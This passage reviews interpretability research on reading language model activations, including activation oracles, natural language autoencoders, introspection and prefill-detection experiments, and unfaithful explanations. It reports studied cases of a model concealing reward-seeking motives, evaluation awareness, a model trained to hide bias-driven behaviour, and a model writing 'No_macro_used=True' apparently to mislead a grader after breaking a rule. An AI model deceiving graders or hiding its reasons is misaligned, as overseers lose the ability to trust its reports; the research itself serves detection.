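The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, the program adds one activation from the examined model at each placeholder:

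h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the program adds (6, 8) to h. The oracle then generates its answer without access to the text that v came from.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds. Some are questions about an instruction the oracle can't see, such as what tone an assistant has when told to talk like a pirate. Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations it receives. This last kind needs no labels, so any text can provide examples.

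The tests were very different from the training tasks. In one, versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, only slightly better than the 52% for earlier methods. On three of four such tasks, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even when the comparison included methods that only prompt the model.

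The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. "What will she hide under the flowerpot?" implies that she will hide something, and an oracle that wasn't trained to express uncertainty will probably name an object whether or not she does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for questions with two options. The experimenters ask whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", ask again with the options reversed, and average the results.

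Like probes, oracles can miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training, but little benefit on the safety tasks tested.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and Chalnev arrived independently at a similar design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The Anthropic version works as follows:

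1. The model under study processes a text, and the program copies its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. A verbalizer, which starts as a copy of that model, receives h in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
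4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both parts on these guesses, and a penalty during the main training helped keep the descriptions readable.

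The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the autoencoder always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, if the error were 0.12 and the variance 0.40, the FVE would be 0.70. Anthropic's autoencoders typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

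### Editing the reason for a word or a number

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited one of them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

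h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

At a strength α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the description was right about the rabbit, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote mice in any couplet. Deleting the rabbit without naming another animal would be a cleaner test. The successful line also doesn't show much planning, since "His hunger was like a" would suit either animal.

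The researchers partly answered this objection with an edit that did not name the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting difference to the activation at a single token of the formula, made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. The reward was therefore at least part of the reason the model gave even numbers. But the behaviour varied with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

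In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though a reader might take the line for clutter. Confirming that the model added the line for this reason would require an intervention like the one on the even numbers.

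### An unstated suspicion of being tested

A reason can also concern the whole situation, as when a model behaves well because it represents the task as a test. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, generated descriptions, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, in which the model never stated any suspicion. They flagged 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% from ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

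The comparison with ordinary conversations is essential because one flagged description out of 50 is enough to flag the whole transcript. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would get a flag by accident.

Nobody can check the suspicion directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. The rate rose when they added a direction associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within noise.

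The method also missed cases where the model openly said it suspected a test. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's own words did. It often skipped the relevant passage because it sampled only 50 tokens, but even descriptions of tokens next to a stated suspicion did not mention the suspicion. The rates are therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

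### Why the recipe contains chocolate

Researchers gave one version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive for adding chocolate to recipes. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An investigator who reran a recipe request could find that the model keeps adding chocolate, but might reasonably call that a default.

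Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate. The agent succeeded if it established in its report that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining activations. In a typical success, the agent obtained a recipe with chocolate and found descriptions linking the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

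Most runs still failed, and the result depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. The output of one trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. Autoencoders also did not help when the agent could search only the pretraining data, because the agent often found the invented study there almost immediately. When the agent could also search the later training data, it mostly looked there instead, and an autoencoder raised its success rate.

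The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights also contained knowledge of the invented study. This need not be a problem for an auditor, since that knowledge came from the model under investigation. But it is a problem for someone asking why this particular recipe contains chocolate, because the verbalizer could have decoded only "chocolate" from the activation and added the connection to reward models from its own weights.

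### The reader's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested how much such readers add to what the original text already provides. The first test used a common benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. A reader trained on LatentQA answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The same language model, without that training, also scored 64% when it was given the original text instead of the activations. With a Ministral model, the score was 68% from the text alone and 61% from the activations. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reader found anything beyond the text.

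To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the examined model facts about fictional people, then gave the reader model activations from questions about them. The reader model identified 72% of the people's countries correctly when they matched the countries suggested by their names. It identified 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts to break that match, and none when the names and facts were wholly invented.

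They also reversed the test, teaching the invented facts to the reader instead of the examined model. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but only the reader had learned that list.

Karvonen and colleagues answered part of this criticism with a more varied training set and their own version of the shuffled test. For the open models, their oracles got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35% right. The secret words in their other test were also absent from the text. Activation oracles can therefore convey information that the text lacks, though not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes reconstruction of the surrounding text as a serious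 problem for evaluating them. It proposes, among other improvements, reading several layers and tokens at once and training on text that the examined model wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their verbalizer has less room to draw new inferences because it receives a single activation and no question. They acknowledge that it could still infer more than the activation contains. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes quote the input, but the length limit prevents them from copying a long text in full.

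### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

Many specific statements in the descriptions are false. One description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder. The claims in its descriptions were plausible 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, 28% when about a named entity and 24% when about a detail.

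Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, and they give more weight to claims that recur at nearby tokens because those claims were more often true in their tests. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. These checks all concerned claims about the input text, and nobody can check a claim about the model's reasons in the same way.

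Better reconstruction would not necessarily fix this. Zhang and Turner trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, starting one from ordinary guesses by Claude and the other from deliberately false ones. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 with only 7.6% of its claims plausible, and the second reached 0.68 with only 0.7% plausible. The scores may be close because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

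*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of it. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction scores stay the same, but descriptions that mention either animal now name the wrong one.

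Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely, but this doesn't show that the descriptions' claims are true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related check that reverses a claim and measures how much worse reconstruction gets. This check is also limited, because reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

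Denamganaï tested truth more directly. A language model wrote short, true accounts of conversations, then made false rivals by changing one or two claims. Another model had to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's description. Its score was the share of rivals ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half. Since some lineups gave away the answer, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversation and calculated the gain:

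gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B, with scores of 0.615 and 0.563, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. A judge reading the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. An activation oracle gained 19%, but it received only the generic request "Describe this text."

A second experiment tested whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model also gave without it. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish the two cases. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and for Qwen, judges reading them gained at most 8%. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, an audit of two released autoencoders, also concludes that descriptions can mention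 an influence without showing whether it changed the outcome. These results come from released autoencoders for fairly small models and may not carry over to Opus 4.6, but they are a good reason not to accept a description alone as an explanation.

### Testing a description of the flowerpot

Suppose an investigator obtains descriptions at the ten tokens before the flowerpot first appears in the story about the key. Seven mention a hidden object, and one mentions a spare key for a neighbour. The hidden object is the better hypothesis to test first because it recurs.

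The next step is to give a language model the same opening but no activations, and ask what might follow. If it also predicts a hidden object, the verbalizer may have inferred one from the kind of story. The description would then add little evidence, though it could still be right, since the original model could have drawn the same inference.

Rerunning a model from the same token can narrow what we conclude from a description of its activation there. The activation depends only on the model's weights and the text so far, so every continuation from that token starts from the same activation. If only 5 of 20 continuations contain a hidden key, the key was at most one of several possibilities at that point, regardless of the description. Reruns can also help choose which activations to describe in a long story, because each description takes hundreds of tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and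 colleagues consider it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

To test the reason itself, the investigator deletes the hidden object from the descriptions without replacing it, and uses the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They add the differences between the two sets at the same ten tokens and regenerate the story with the original random draws. For comparison, they repeat this with an unrelated edit and with random vectors of the same size. The description passes the test if the story stays coherent and only the first edit removes both the key and the flowerpot. If nothing changes, the description may be false, or the plan may be at another layer or spread over more tokens, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect happened when their edits to the rabbit failed.

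## Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

Asking the model that wrote the story whether it meant to put the flowerpot there would be simpler than having a second model describe an activation and then testing that description before relying on it. Models readily answer such questions, but the answer could come entirely from rereading the story, as any reader might, rather than from how the model produced it. Experimenters therefore need a way to find out what the answer depends on.

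### The word "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether changing a model's earlier activations changed its answer when asked if it meant what it wrote. The experimenter asks the model what word it thinks of when it reads a line, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and prefills its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 typically answers that the word was an accident.

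Lindsey then repeated the test with a representation of bread added to the model's activations. To get it, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The program adds a multiple of v to the activations at the tokens of the sentence about the clock, which comes before the prefilled word. The text stays the same, but Opus 4.1 now tends to accept "bread" as intended. It also makes up a reason why bread came to mind.

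Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. The apology rate is the share of replies that did. Lindsey plots these rates without giving figures, but describes the drop as significant within a certain range of layers. The scoring was somewhat generous, since a reply that claimed the word and then backed away from the claim did not count as an apology.

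Two controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey injected the vector for another word, and measured the drop in apologies from the rate with that vector or the rate with no injection, whichever was lower. A general disturbance from the injection therefore can't explain the drop. Injecting "bread" later, at the tokens of the question about intent, had no similar effect, although it should have if the vector only made the model more agreeable about bread.

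The effect in Opus 4.1 peaked at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. A layer about two-thirds of the way through, which worked best in Lindsey's other tests of self-report, was not effective here. Among nine Claude models released before Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the others showed smaller ones.

To decide whether it meant "bread", a model could work out again what it would have said about a ticking clock, or it could consult what it computed while reading the sentence. The injection changed only those earlier computations, so the answer must draw on them at least in part. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with what the model was about to say. Nobody has yet identified those heads in the Claude models.

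### Haggis and other free choices

Adding a vector puts a model into a state it would never reach by itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) instead used activations from ordinary prompts in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They paired an open-ended request, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a specific request to describe haggis. When they gave the open-ended request and prefilled the reply with "Haggis is", the model usually reported, correctly, that someone had prefilled it.

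They then replaced the stored results of processing the open request with those from the haggis request. A language model stores these results for every token so that later tokens can attend to them. Before the swap, the model's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics where it reliably detected a prefill. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of those topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

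The researchers could also cause the opposite error. When the model had chosen its own food and they swapped in the haggis request, it reported that its genuine answer was a prefill. This worked in all eight topics when they picked the best moment for the swap, and in five of eight when they made it at the first generated token. The swap could also come after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison when someone asks rather than while it writes.

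Asvin G. and Lindsey call the stored content the model's intent, but the swapped-in activations for "Describe haggis" also carry the request itself. The model may have accepted a reply about haggis because the user seemed to have asked for one, so the experiment can't separate a planned detail from a requested one.

A model can also be wrong about what the prompt requested. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, researchers asked models for a haiku on one topic and injected another. The models wrote about the injected topic and misreported the request, even when a warning named the original topic. When the researchers instead put the second topic in the prompt as plain text, the same warning made a 7-billion-parameter model switch to the topic named in the warning for six of eight topic pairs. The injected topic was therefore harder to override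 than an actual request.

### Why accepting a word doesn't make it deliberate

In Lindsey's experiment, the model accepted a word it had neither chosen nor written. Its "yes" meant at most that the word matched something in its earlier activations. A planned detail would pass this check, but so would a default, such as the name Elias, if the model represented it before writing it. The free choices in the haggis study were also partly defaults. Over 50 runs of each open request, the chat-trained Llama settled on far fewer topics than the version without that training.

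Random details raise a more basic problem, because questioning the model can't show whether they came from it. Suppose the story about the key reads "under a doormat", and the model had given "doormat" a probability of 0.2 at that point. The sampler may have drawn the word, or an experimenter may have typed it in. The text is the same in both cases, so the activations are too. The model can judge only by how well the word fits what it would have written.

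The best possible guess follows from two probabilities. Let p(w) be the model's probability for the word w and q(w) the experimenter's probability of planting it. If the experimenter plants a word in half of all trials, then

P(planted | w) = q(w) / ( p(w) + q(w) )

If "bread" is one of 50 words the experimenter is equally likely to plant, q is 0.02. With a made-up p of 0.0001, the probability that the word was planted is 99.5%. If the experimenter instead picks "doormat" from five equally likely hiding places, q is 0.2, the same as p, and the probability is 50%. Lindsey's test is easy because bread has nothing to do with a clock. The filler in a story is usually more like the doormat, a detail the model could plausibly have written itself.

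### Noticing an injected thought

In a related test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own reply. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

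A negative result is weak evidence, as in the tests for planned words. If half of the trials contain an injection, a "no" from the model only lowers the probability that a given trial contains one from 50% to 44%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the mechanism by which Gemma-3-27B detects an injection. By default, "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "No". Other features, in the layers soon after the injection, respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". Many weak signals contribute, and no single direction in the activations accounts for detection.

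The ability to detect an injection depends on training. The version of Gemma without chat training claimed an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Removing the chat model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to false alarms in 7.3% of trials. A model's denial may therefore reflect a habit of denying that it has any thoughts.

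### Recognising inserted text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere studied whether models recognise longer insertions. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether all of its previous content was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

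When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed. It never disowned text it had written. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions recognised and the share of genuine text accepted. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%, and Opus 4.5 scored 55% to 68%. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, recognised almost none of the insertions. Models rarely disowned their own text; Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 7.9%.

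The recognition rate depended on several things:

- **Style.** Having another model rephrase the insertion multiplied the odds of recognition by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Opus 4.5, that would turn a rate of 10% into about 34%. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such effect.
- **Preference.** Arguing against the model's usual choice multiplied the odds by 3.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, but by less than 2 for the Claude models.
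- **The question.** With the most helpful prompting, Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Removing the mention of a "prefill attack" from the question lowered accuracy, while warning models in advance raised recognition and false alarms alike.
- **Formatting.** Evaluation software had left hidden tags in some messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers.
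- **Success.** In coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work.

When a model is asked whether it meant a detail, much of its answer could come from reading the text closely, without any access to its earlier intentions. It might also call details deliberate if they turn out well and incidental if they don't, which is especially awkward for anyone asking about a detail such as a flowerpot.

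Models rarely mention that a turn in a conversation has been replaced unless they are asked. In a further test with 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in fixed conversations. Opus 4.6 did best when they asked about replacements. Given one original and one replaced turn, it rated the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. When the models were simply asked to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned a replacement, and they seldom did.

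### Introspection or a general sense of oddity?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could pass the injected-thought test by noticing that something is odd, without inspecting its own states. The paper adds a condition that changes the prompt instead of the activations, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept. A model that monitors its internal states should be able to tell this apart from an injection.

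The three models tested this way could not reliably tell injections from altered prompts. Llama-3.1-70B detected injections well when its only options were "injection" and "nothing", but it also labelled many altered prompts as injections. Its accuracy fell to near chance once it could choose "changed prompt" as a third answer. Gemma-3-27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything.

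They also raise an objection that better controls would not resolve. Every computation in a language model uses the model's activations, yet nobody says that a model introspects when it labels a film review as positive. In their view, introspection requires a separate process that monitors the original computation, and showing that such a process exists takes evidence about mechanisms as well as behaviour.

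The first objection applies less well to the "bread" experiment. Injecting the matching word made the model less likely to report that something was wrong, whereas a mechanism that detects oddities should have made such reports more likely. The second objection does apply, because comparing a word with a stored prediction may be an ordinary computation. But an investigator who only wants to know why a flowerpot is in a story doesn't need to settle whether this counts as introspection. An answer that reliably tracked the relevant activations would be useful either way.

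Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, accept that models detect when a concept has been injected but doubt that they detect which one. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but its rate of correct identification did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

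The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent link to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model first detects that something unusual has happened and then guesses what it was, and that the injection sometimes pushes it towards the right word. To separate the two stages, they replaced the "Ok." in the model's earlier turn with the concept word. This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.

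Some of the detections are doubtful as well. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald still find an effect beyond this bias toward agreeing, because at the better settings Qwen reported injections more often than it agreed to any of the false claims.

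Their conclusion does not carry over directly to the prefilled word. Lindsey's effect depended on the injected concept matching the word, so that check must be sensitive to content. Injection also worked best at different layers for the two abilities, which suggests that they have different mechanisms. A model might be able to confirm that "bread" matches its earlier state but not to name bread when asked what that state contained.

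### Signals behind a denial

One reply to the sceptics is that a model can detect more than it reports. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which a model denied noticing an injection. They converted its middle-layer activations into token scores and found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the last layers lowered it again. On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", an injection lowered the ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the signal.

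*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows how much the prompt can matter. By default, injecting a concept into the stored results of an earlier part of the conversation had a negligible effect on the model's answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such results, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of trials.

There is also some evidence that models are not just reacting to odd text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models where in a prompt an injection had occurred. When the researchers swapped a word in the text and injected nothing, three models located the change in only 0.87% to 11.13% of trials, though they might have done better if asked about odd words. None of these results shows that a model can tell a planned detail from a default, because every injection comes from outside and serves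 no purpose in the text.

### A fairer test

A test of ordinary details needs to include some whose origins the experimenter already knows. For short stories, it could run as follows:

1. Have the model write many stories, and use reruns and interventions to find some details that are planned, some that are defaults and some that are random.
2. In other stories, plant a detail taken from the model's own reruns, so that neither its style nor its oddity gives it away.
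3. Ask about all the details in the same neutral words, for example whether changing the flowerpot to a doormat would have required other changes. Reverse the order of the options in half of the trials, and don't mention tampering.
4. Put the same questions to a different model that sees only the text.

The wording matters because the only answers to Lindsey's question are "meant" and "accident", and neither is accurate for a word that somebody else inserted. The planted details also help check the set-up. If the experimenter draws them with the same probabilities as the model, the model should pick them out no better than chance, by the argument about the doormat. A higher score would mean that something else, such as formatting, had revealed which details were planted.

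A second model serves as a comparison because a good reader can often tell that a flowerpot was mentioned to set up a hidden key. Suppose the author model classifies 70 of 100 details correctly and the reader 66 of another 100 (invented numbers). The standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 7 percentage points, so a lead of 4 points doesn't show that the author has an advantage. The two models may also differ in how well they read. To account for this, each model can write half of the stories and judge all of them, which shows whether both do better on their own stories.

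Nobody appears to have run such a test on ordinary filler. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) comes closest, with a test on the most common filler word, "the". While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe". The benchmark tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

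Cetoli measured each token's surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In every model, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swapped word was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an unaltered answer. The share of replies that mentioned an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. Some gave a false explanation instead. Gemma 3 27B commented on "scarf" and added, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" as if it were its own mistake.

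The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected tampering, since any text is harder to predict after a stray "scarf". Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that Llama's verdict on a prefill did not depend on its internal measure of surprise. The made-up explanations are more relevant to someone asking about a flowerpot, because in them the models claimed, unprompted, to have intended a word that a program had inserted. But Cetoli didn't ask the models whether they had meant the word, and the inserted words made their sentences nonsensical, unlike ordinary filler.

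## Checking the reasons a model gives for its choices

A model can correctly accept a detail as its own and still give the wrong reason for choosing it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Its attribution graph showed instead that one process estimated the sum while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

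The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. Its explanation is a fair justification of the answer, since the school method does give 95, and "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. But the explanation is a confabulation if taken as an account of what happened inside the model. Something similar could easily happen with a story, because many published essays discuss why authors include particular details. A model can therefore produce a literary reason for a flowerpot whether or not that reason influenced its choice.

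People invent reasons too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. In later experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they had not made, much as some models explained a word that a program had inserted.

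Human self-reports are sometimes more accurate than this. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that studies of how people weigh the features of their options have reached different conclusions. The best result is a correlation of about 0.80 between the weights people report and the weights their choices imply. So one invented reason is not enough to dismiss all the other reasons a person or model gives.

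### Changing the reason

If a model gives a factor as a reason for including a detail, changing that factor should usually change how often the detail appears. Changing a factor the model leaves out should make little difference. An explanation can fail by citing a factor that had no effect or by omitting one that did.

Take an invented prompt: "Write a story about a retired sailor whose daughter, a vet, comes to visit." In the story, the sailor has a dog with a limp. Asked why, the model answers that the limp gives the daughter a chance to use her skills. The investigator generates 200 stories from the original prompt and 200 from each of two altered versions:

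| Prompt | Stories with a limping dog |
|---|---|
| Original | 120 (60%) |
| The daughter is an accountant | 112 (56%) |
| The father is a retired teacher | 30 (15%) |

The standard error of the difference between the first two rates is about 5 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points is compatible with no effect. The drop of 45 points in the last row is far too large to be due to chance. The model's explanation included the daughter's job, which had no detectable effect, but left out the father's, which had a large one. The father's job may have had this effect because the model learned to associate old sailors with old dogs.

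These rates describe the model's stories in general. To learn about this particular story, the investigator would need to change the daughter's job and reuse the original random draws, as Chatzi and colleagues did with Captain Lyra.

The model also gives a purpose for its choice, which is harder to test. Suppose limping dogs had become rare when the daughter was an accountant instead of a vet. The model might have added the limp so that she could treat it, or only because it associates vets with injured animals. Limping dogs would become rarer in either case, so only the tests for planning could distinguish the two.

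### Hints that go unmentioned

Most experiments on omitted reasons use multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to add a hint and see whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. They biased models towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' written reasoning did not mention the influence. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

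Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (influenced answers that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced answers)

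Overall it was 7,161 out of 10,276, or 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
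| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text, and rarely changed an answer.

The higher rates don't show that models have become more candid since 2025. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in the earlier study, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, broader scoring and possible updates to the model. A second scoring method, which started with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same responses. So such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters worded the hints and what they counted as an acknowledgement.

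Some of the apparent omissions may also be cases where the hint had no effect. An unsure model may change its answer for other reasons, and if it switches to a random wrong option, it has a one in three chance of picking the hinted one. Counting switches to the other two wrong options gives an estimate of how often this happens. If there were 60 of those, about 30 of the switches to the hinted option would probably be unrelated to the hint too.

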